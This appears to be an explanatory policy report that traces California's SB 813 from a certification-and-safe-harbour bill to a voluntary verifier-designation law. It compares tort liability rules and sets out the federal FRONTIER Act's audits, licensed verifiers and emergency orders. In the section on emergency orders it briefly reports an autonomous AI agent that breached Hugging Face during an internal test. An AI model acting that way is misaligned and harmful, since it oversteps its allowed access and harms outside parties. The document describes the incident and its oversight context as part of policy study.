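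The bill no longer included the plans, certificates, three-year terms, self-audits or IVOs' annual reports. The commission shrank to seven members and moved to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was to set it up by 1 July 2027. Two seats were reserved for businesses that develop or use AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The January version had barred employees of such businesses from the commission. The change gave industry the voice it had asked for in 2025, but it also gave those businesses a say in the standards for assessing AI. If another bill, AB 1709, created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission", that body would take over the commission's work.

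The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why auditors needed attention first. Legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then removed them from bills. An early draft of SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Drafts of bills on companion chatbots and health-care AI contained similar requirements. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and accountable. It based this on a letter opposing AB 1405, in which business groups had asked for auditors with recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct.

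The list of supporters grew to include the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, Children Now, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that had recommended a central AI council in 2024. The consumer lawyers and civil-society groups were no longer listed as opponents. TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association remained opposed, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it.

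The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 1 July, with amendments that answered some of the requests:

- Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted the Legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the commission, so that no branch of government would dominate it. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee received one appointment each. The Governor kept four.
- TechNet objected that a Californian definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules. The amendments told the commission to follow existing audit frameworks where practicable, and to accept reports that companies had already prepared for similar requirements. This reduced the duplication but kept the Californian definition.
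- The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested adding staff or relying on working groups, which the bill already required. The membership stayed at seven.
- The Chamber also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and review by the courts. The committee suggested that they should, but the amended text did not say so.

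Other amendments gave the accountancy seat to a practising accountant with AI experience instead of the president of the state accountancy board. They also added technical staff and the ability to manage conflicts of interest to the criteria for becoming an IVO.

### Why the commission and the two tiers disappeared

None of the official documents explains this change. The most likely reasons appear in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 5 August, which CalMatters reproduces. The committee estimated that the commission would create ongoing costs, "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars". The agency, which had only opened on 1 July 2026, would have to hire AI experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards, take the standards through rulemaking, build a website for outside proposals, and find staff and office space.

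The California Department of Technology had "serious concerns" about overlap with its own work. SB 53 already required the department to recommend updates to the legal definitions for frontier AI. A second body working on the same subject could make conflicting recommendations, and the same outside experts might have to advise both.

Cost was probably not the only reason, because the Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 13 August with the commission and both tiers still in it. According to the action history, McNerney, the bill's author, removed them by amendment on 24 August. The new text closely matched the objections. It dropped the seven-member commission that the Chamber of Commerce had criticised and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing body that already contains the Department of Technology. The agency would identify standards instead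 of writing them. McNerney may have given up the commission to save money, avoid the overlap, reduce opposition in the last week of the session, or all three.

A smaller change followed on 26 August. The text of 24 August had defined an IVO as an auditor without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Read strictly, this could have excluded an auditor that depended on its clients' fees. The amendments removed the word "financial" and added a rule that allows such fees.

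By the final vote, the Senate's analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. The Alliance said a Californian scheme was premature and lacked adequate safeguards for the competence of IVOs. It wanted the state to rely on national and international accreditation instead, and feared that courts would come to expect the voluntary audits. The listed supporters were Anthropic, Encode and Fathom. Anthropic argued that ordinary audits examine a company's internal controls, whereas IVOs would have the skill to test advanced models directly and "check the homework" of developers. It called the bill a "simple but important step" and said more work remained before the law required independent evaluation.

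The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day. The official action history gives the Senate vote as 37 to 0, but the roll call on LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows 39 votes in favour, none against and one senator absent. The bill became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 when Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### The enacted law, section by section

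The law adds five short sections to the Government Code, which GovBuddy prints in full.

The definitions in Section 8898 make every IVO an "AI auditor", which ties it to audits of compliance with state law. Yet a later section says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. A laboratory that only tests models for dangerous capabilities does not clearly fit the definition, though it seems to be the kind of body Anthropic had in mind. The agency may have to settle this when it writes the criteria.

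Section 8898.1 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for applications, designation and removal. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the information the agency needs to apply its criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods that it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least four criteria:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
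- whether it has staff, or can engage people, with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that company and no control by the company over its conclusions.

Under the criterion on conflicts of interest, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying only for a favourable report, but does not stop it from hiring a different IVO next time.

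The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misstatements in applications, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

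The list no longer includes harm caused by a system that the IVO assessed, although the agency could add it. An IVO is therefore judged mainly on its conduct, whereas the 2025 text also counted harm caused by products it had approved.

The 2025 text required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO, but the enacted law has no such requirement. It sets a deadline for writing the rules but none for designating an IVO, and it does not say how long a designation lasts. The agency must publish its criteria, review them regularly and align them with existing audit standards where practicable. It must also state on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

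Section 8898.2 requires the agency to consult, as appropriate, with groups such as auditors, academics, AI companies, consumer and labour organisations and standards bodies. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria, and report their findings to the Legislature. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but need not include consumer or labour organisations. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce had complained in 2025 that MROs would shut industry out, and the final law more than addresses that complaint.

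Section 8898.3 requires each IVO to report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any relevant changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It need not include the IVO's findings, so legislators will not receive the yearly account of AI capabilities, risks and test results proposed in the 2025 text. An IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

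Under section 8898.4, nothing in the chapter requires a company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

### AB 1405, the registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Its auditor registry has standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry idea is as old as the MRO proposal. In April 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bauer-Kahan's bill would have required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out any audit required by law or regulation, and would have created a central place to find an auditor. Another analysis from that spring mentions a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

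Of the two laws, AB 1405 applies to AI auditors in general, and SB 813 only to those with proven expertise in assessing risk. Versions of SB 813 from June and July 2026 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but that condition was removed in August. The enacted SB 813 does not mention AB 1405, so it does not specify whether an IVO must also appear in the registry.

A registry matters most when companies must hire from it. The Assembly privacy committee wrote in July that no California bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law, and SB 813 does not change this.

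### The three versions compared

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private body | MRO | IVO, the higher tier of AI auditor | IVO, an AI auditor with recognised expertise in risk |
| State body in charge | Attorney General | New seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the standards? | Each MRO | The commission; outside experts may propose advanced standards | Each IVO proposes its own methods; the agency identifies existing standards |
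| What does the private body do? | Certifies models and applications, and withdraws certificates | Assesses whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum | Assesses risks for companies that choose to hire it |
| Length of designation | Three years | Not stated | Not stated |
| Check on independence | Attorney General's judgement and a yearly self-audit | Commission may suspend auditors over conflicts of interest | Agency criteria; fees may not depend on results |
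| Can the state remove it because a product caused harm? | Yes, if the harm is significant | Not listed as a ground | Not listed as a ground |
| Annual report from the private body | AI capabilities, risks and overall test results | None | Methods, governance and funding |
| Must companies take part? | No | No | No |
| Legal effect | Affirmative defence for certified products | Missing a standard does not by itself create liability | The same, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |

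### Implementation so far

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The Government Operations Agency will then have one year to convene the working groups and publish its criteria. If it uses the whole year and designates its first IVOs only afterwards, their first annual reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

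## Should certification protect AI companies from lawsuits?

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a company's one large reward for certifying its products was protection from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The value of that protection depends on how hard it would otherwise be for plaintiffs to win.

### What an injured person has to prove

Under California's standard jury instructions, a claimant suing for negligence must prove that the defendant was careless (fell below the standard of care), that the claimant suffered harm, and that the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing it. Each point must be shown to be more likely true than not. The judge must also accept that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt when a car hits a pedestrian. If the claimant was partly to blame, the damages fall in proportion.

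In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, carelessness is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because much of the evidence is in the developer's test results and internal messages. The claimant's lawyers have to obtain these through the courts and pay experts to interpret them.

Some claimants can avoid that work. California holds manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every reasonable care, a rule called strict product liability. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to software sold separately.

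### One fatal accident under four rules

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the analysis for the April hearing, tests the bill on a hypothetical accident. A developer obtains a certificate for a self-driving application and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems with the software but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian.

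Under ordinary negligence law, the pedestrian's family can sue both companies. The family has a strong case against the operator, which knew about the problems. Its case against the developer is harder to make. It has to show, for example, that the developer released the software without proper testing, and the developer can reply that the operator's decision was the real cause of the death. Whichever company loses pays damages, often through an insurer.

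The March 2025 text would have ended most such cases early, leaving the family to bear the loss. A defendant, whether developer or operator, needed to prove only that an MRO's certificate for the application was in force when the accident happened. The defence covered every kind of claim for injury or property damage, apparently including strict product liability. The one exception was intentional misconduct, which the committee called "an extremely high bar". A company that knew about a fault but hoped it would cause no harm would probably still have been protected.

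Suing the MRO for issuing a bad certificate would probably have failed too, because the clause did not prevent an MRO from using the same defence. The committee suggested that the only party left to sue might be the Attorney General, who had approved the MRO. But California law generally protects public bodies from suits over discretionary licensing decisions.

McNerney agreed in April to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which entered the bill's text on 1 May. If the application had a certificate at the time of the accident, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption helped only developers, so the family could have sued the operator as before.

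The presumption may not have helped developers much either. Some presumptions in California require the other side to disprove the presumed fact, while others drop out of the case once the other side produces enough evidence against them. The May text, which CalMatters reproduces, allowed "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption" to overcome it, which suggests the second, weaker kind. A claimant in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The presumption could have helped a developer defeat a poorly supported claim before trial, but it would not have helped against strict product liability, where the developer's care is not the issue.

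The January 2026 text had no rule about lawsuits. Under the June text, failing to meet a state standard would not by itself make a company liable. The July amendments, listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), added the "relevant to, but not conclusive of" wording. It originally referred to an audit of the AI system in the case under a standard that the state had published. The August amendments changed "published" to "identified", because the state would no longer write standards, and dropped the words that tied the audit to the system in the case.

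Under the enacted rule, the family can sue both companies and has to prove the same things as in any negligence case. If the developer had paid for an audit under an identified standard, the court could consider this, but the jury could still decide that the developer had been careless. The audit would give little protection to an operator that had seen the problems itself.

| Rule | Whom could the family sue successfully? | Who must prove what? | Who pays? |
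|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The operator, and the developer if it was careless | The family proves carelessness, harm and causation | The companies that lose, or their insurers |
| Affirmative defence, March 2025 | Only a company that committed intentional misconduct | The company proves that the certificate was in force | The family bears the loss |
| Rebuttable presumption, agreed April 2025 | The operator as before, and the developer if evidence overcomes the presumption | The family produces evidence of the developer's carelessness, then proves its case as usual | The operator, and the developer if it also loses |
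| Audit as evidence, enacted 2026 | The operator, and the developer if it was careless | As in ordinary negligence, but the court may consider an audit | As in ordinary negligence |

### Reasons to protect certified companies

A company that volunteers for certification pays for the audit, opens its records and fixes what the auditor finds, all of which a competitor can avoid by staying out. The 2025 bill's findings therefore promised "legal and economic incentives" and claimed that a lower risk of litigation would encourage investment. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also welcomed the bill as a way to reward early cooperation. It described the protection as a benefit for developers who could show a genuine, documented effort to meet the standards. The March text was more generous, requiring only the certificate.

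The argument shows that a voluntary scheme needs some reward, but not that the reward must be this large. The reward only has to be worth more to the company than the cost of joining. Legislators had little basis for comparing the reward with that cost, since no MRO existed to quote a price.

Another reason for legal protection is predictability. A court usually decides what counted as reasonable care years after the accident, on the facts of one case, and another jury may disagree. A developer therefore can't be sure how much testing is enough when deciding how much to do. The Reason Foundation preferred standards that developers could meet in advance to accountability shaped by litigation.

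The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could use an MRO's standards without any special defence, and that injured people would keep their right to sue if the standards proved inadequate. This answers the complaint about slowness fairly well, because a published standard would give courts something to work with from the start. It does not remove the uncertainty, since a jury could still decide that the standard was too low. For the developer of a model with millions of users, one such verdict could bring many similar claims. But the freedom to reject a standard also lets courts correct a bad one, and the March text would have removed that check.

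The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the presumption in the weaker version might lead to more lawsuits. It estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

Developers also argue that they cannot control everyone who uses their products, so Ball limits the proposed safe harbour to harm from customers' misuse. Ball also wants the protection to match what the private body checks. The framework mainly addresses physical harm and loss of property, so it protects developers from tort suits but not from claims under civil-rights or consumer law. If legislators wanted the private bodies to check for algorithmic bias, Ball would add protection from the corresponding civil-rights claims.

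SB 813 failed this test in 2025. An MRO with a plan for the chatbot market could also have certified the driving application, and its certificate would still have blocked the family's claim. The defence also covered the developer's own careless design, which is unrelated to misuse.

Even Ball's narrower version would remove some of the pressure on developers to prevent misuse. A developer is already unlikely to lose a negligence case over misuse that nobody could have foreseen. The protection therefore matters most where the misuse was foreseeable, such as fraud with a chatbot, which is also where a developer's safeguards can do the most good. The private body's tests would have to replace the threat of a lawsuit.

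### Weaker care and unpaid victims

The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that a certified developer would do only what the certificate required. Testing beyond the minimum costs money, and it would no longer reduce the damages the developer might have to pay. The committee contrasted SB 813, which it thought set a ceiling on safety, with SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have set a floor.

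The incentive would have been even worse for companies that bought certified software, such as fleet operators. They would have been safer in court if they never investigated the software's dangers, because the less they knew, the harder it would have been to show that they had caused harm on purpose.

The best reply is that a developer that grew careless could have lost its certificate, and with it its protection from lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to keep up their standards, as long as the MRO noticed any decline.

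There were two gaps, and the first was timing. The coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its defence even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate, and even if the Attorney General had moved against the MRO. Losing the certificate later would not have revived claims over earlier injuries.

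The second gap was that the March text required MROs to examine developers and security vendors, but not the companies that used certified products. The fleet operator would therefore have received the protection without anyone checking its conduct. The May text closed this gap by limiting the presumption to developers, and the committee's objection is much weaker against that version.

Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent. A company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so it has little more reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times that amount than one that would just bankrupt it. The threat of damages therefore works better for road accidents than for an engineered pandemic, and a safe harbour removes the most deterrence for harms small enough that a company could pay for them.

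The objection about compensation is harder to answer. Certification might reduce the number of accidents, but that does not help the people who are still injured. The committee gave a second example, a certified chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Another bill, SB 243, was going to let families sue over this, and SB 813 would have restricted those suits. (SB 243 became law later in 2025.)

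Congress dealt with a similar problem for childhood vaccines in 1986. It limited lawsuits against manufacturers, but it also set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people with certain injuries. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. SB 813 had no such fund and did not require certified developers to carry insurance.

### How American law treats other approved products

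Following safety regulations usually helps a defendant in an American court but does not guarantee a win. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, explains that a defendant who complied can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken extra precautions. Regulations usually set a minimum standard, and a company may know about dangers that the regulator missed.

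California courts sometimes go further. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the state's Supreme Court refused to hold an aspirin maker liable for printing its warnings only in English, because federal and state rules required only English. But the court itself chose to adopt those rules as the standard of care. The enacted SB 813 is close to the general rule, but applies it to a private audit that a company chose to buy rather than a regulation it had to obey.

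Some medical devices receive much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst during a heart procedure. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a full review, and federal law forbids states from adding their own safety requirements to such devices. The Court treated a damages award under state law as an added requirement. When federal law overrides state law in this way, it is called *preemption*.

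The comparison does not favour the March text:

- The FDA is a government agency, and the Court noted that it spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full review. Devices that go through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours, do not get the same protection. SB 813 set no minimum for the depth of an MRO's review.
- A manufacturer that breaks the FDA's requirements can still face a state lawsuit based on that violation. Under SB 813, a developer that had broken its MRO's standards would have kept its defence until it lost the certificate.
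- *Riegel* protects the manufacturer. A patient can still sue a doctor who used the device carelessly, whereas SB 813 would have protected the fleet operator too.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is a closer precedent than *Riegel* for whether protection persuades companies to volunteer, because device approval is compulsory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism products for fear of enormous lawsuits. The Act lets a seller apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product or service and can approve it at two levels.

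At the lower level, the seller must carry an amount of insurance set by the department, and its liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed that amount. At the higher level, the seller is also presumed to have the defence available to government contractors. A claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave the department information. The presumption is far stronger than the one in SB 813's May text, but a government department does the reviewing, the protection applies only to terrorism, and the insurance leaves some money for victims.

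The Act has attracted organisations well outside the defence industry. The National Football League, for example, obtained approval for its stadium-security guidelines in 2008. This suggests that legal protection can encourage organisations to seek government approval voluntarily, although some might have done so anyway.

The protection has proved less certain in practice than on paper. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from an MGM Resorts hotel in 2017, MGM argued that the Act barred the victims' claims because the concert's security contractor had the department's approval. MGM agreed in 2019 to a settlement of up to $800 million, before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

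The effect of protection on safety is hard to measure under either law. The FDA reserves its full review for the riskiest devices, so a simple comparison of injury rates would make protected devices look worse than they are. The SAFETY Act matters only after a terrorist attack, and there have been too few attacks to compare approved products with others. Arguments for and against a safe harbour for AI therefore rely mostly on reasoning about incentives.

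### Will companies join without a safe harbour?

Some developers already cooperate with outside evaluators. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR about $400,000 of free access to its models when METR investigated an attack involving one of them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Anthropic supported the final version of SB 813, which offers no safe harbour, and wants the law to require independent evaluation. But these are large companies with a public interest in safety, and OpenAI was responding to a specific incident, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a small developer with a routine product would do.

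The Judiciary Committee thought the trust of buyers, consumers and government purchasing officers might be enough of a reward for certification. Fathom similarly claimed that verified companies would gain a market advantage under later versions of the bill. This is plausible when the buyer has a lot to lose. A hospital that cannot test a diagnostic system itself might pay more for one that an independent body has examined. It is less plausible for a free chatbot, whose users may never hear about the audit. The enacted law gives companies no official seal to advertise.

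Government contracts could be a stronger incentive, because a state can refuse to buy unverified products. The January 2026 text would have had the new commission recommend purchasing requirements to state agencies, but the enacted law does not mention them. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems, objecting that parts of it would delay existing technology projects and raise their cost.

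Insurers might charge verified companies less, but to do so with confidence, they would need evidence that verified products lead to fewer or smaller claims. Nobody can collect that evidence until verifiers start work. A broad safe harbour would also weaken the incentive to seek verification for an insurance discount, because a company that nobody can sue needs little liability insurance.

The remaining benefit in the enacted law is modest. A company can point to its audit in court, but it could probably have done so without SB 813. An audit report that lists unsolved problems could also help a claimant prove that the company knew about them. Companies with serious problems, whose products most need checking, therefore have a reason to avoid an audit.

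Courts could still make audits hard to refuse. The Business Software Alliance warned that the clause might turn a voluntary audit into "a de facto expectation" and make companies that skipped it look careless. But the law makes only the existence of an audit relevant and does not address the lack of one. Judges cannot apply the clause until the state identifies some standards, which may not happen before 2028.

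The coalition that opposed the safe harbour in 2025 wanted the Legislature to regulate AI developers like the makers of other potentially harmful products. The state would then not need to offer developers an incentive to take part in certification.

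## How do other American laws and bills use independent verifiers?

California's enacted law lets each company choose whether to hire a verifier. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay for a yearly audit. A bill in Congress would add a second check by having a federally licensed verifier judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress has not passed it.

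### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger companies have more duties, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
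|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

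A company has to meet both money tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would need the yearly auditor but not the IVO, however dangerous its models were. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those companies.

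The verifiers would look only at "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. SB 813 of 2025 was much broader, since an MRO could have certified driving software or a companion chatbot.

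### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A *compliance audit* checks whether staff ran the tests, while an *adequacy assessment* checks whether the tests could detect the danger and whether the safeguards would contain it. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit every year but fail the assessment.

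The House bill gives the two jobs to different kinds of verifier. The compliance auditor needs no licence, but must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must:

- describe whether the developer substantially complied with its framework;
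- explain any material departures and recommend improvements;
- assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework;
- disclose the methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send that copy to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had asked for such reports.

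The IVO would have the harder task of deciding whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. SB 813 of 2025 did not define "acceptable".

This test leaves much to the IVO's judgement. For example, a model that brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a one-in-100 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The test also permits more danger in a more useful model, even if the people who would suffer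 the disaster are not the ones who enjoy the benefits.

Supporters regard the bill's flexibility as its main strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in a statute, because AI capabilities and good practice keep changing. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. However, the standard is general enough that the verifiers and the officials who license them would make much of the value judgement.

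### How the government would license and discipline verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs and have 180 days from enactment to write the rules. As under the first SB 813, an applicant would submit a plan covering its metrics and methods, its procedure for getting developers to correct problems, its way of keeping up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

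The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. Companies might otherwise have to hire a verifier when none was available, which could happen while verifiers are scarce. Under this condition, the duty would also never begin if no applicant qualified.

The federal bill's grounds for revoking a licence closely follow those in the March 2025 text of SB 813: a misleading plan, failure to follow it, loss of independence and obsolete methods. The federal bill is stricter about results. California's Attorney General could have acted if a certified product caused significant harm, whereas the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model that the IVO had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, even if it had caused no harm. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended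 an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act on it, so it would have a strong reason to document any problems it found.

The threat of lawsuits would give IVOs almost no further reason to be careful. The House bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it has assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity covers careless work as well as honest mistakes, though without some protection a small verifier might be unable to buy insurance against a billion-dollar claim. Injured people could still sue developers, who receive no such immunity. SB 813 of 2025 had instead offered its main legal protection to the companies whose products passed verification.

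The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed verifiers, compare their capacity with demand, identify barriers to new entrants, and assess how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry. These reports would give Congress an early warning if one or two firms came to dominate the market, but Congress would still have to act. SB 813 has never required such a review.

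### From a bad report to an emergency order

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide an unwelcome finding. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or would do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response, which the developer would have to pass to the Under Secretary. If the IVO concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file another report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier result.

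These duties cover models that a developer uses only internally, which can still cause harm outside the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

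A poor assessment would not automatically keep a model off the market, and an IVO could not veto a release. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, withholding reports or misrepresenting facts. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's advice, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

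The Secretary of Commerce could. If a model presented an *imminent* catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a referral. The procedure has two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
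2. A final order needs a written finding based on facts, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The bill also bars other federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict frontier models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans, but it also lets a developer keep selling a model that is not imminently dangerous even after an IVO has found the developer's precautions inadequate.

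### Federal law against state law

The dispute over whether to preempt state law has shaped the bill more than disagreement about verifiers has. It began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released on 4 June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026).

The sponsors changed several other parts between June and July. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft, licensed IVOs would have checked both compliance and adequacy for every large developer. The draft set the threshold at $500 million in revenue and assigned licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill created the separate,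 unlicensed compliance auditor, reserved IVOs for the very large developers, and moved licensing to the new Under Secretary. It also dropped the draft's whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. This also weakens the verifiers, because insiders often know what a company has not shown its auditor.

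The July text's preemption clause covered fewer subjects but had no time limit. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The clause would have ended Illinois's compulsory audits, but SB 813 would probably have survived because it imposes no duties on developers.

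Trahan then changed her approach and, on 19 November, published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so nobody can yet compare the Illinois audit with the new federal minimum.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July bill was referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Even if they approve it, a floor vote may be slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the July bill's sponsors will have to start again in January unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

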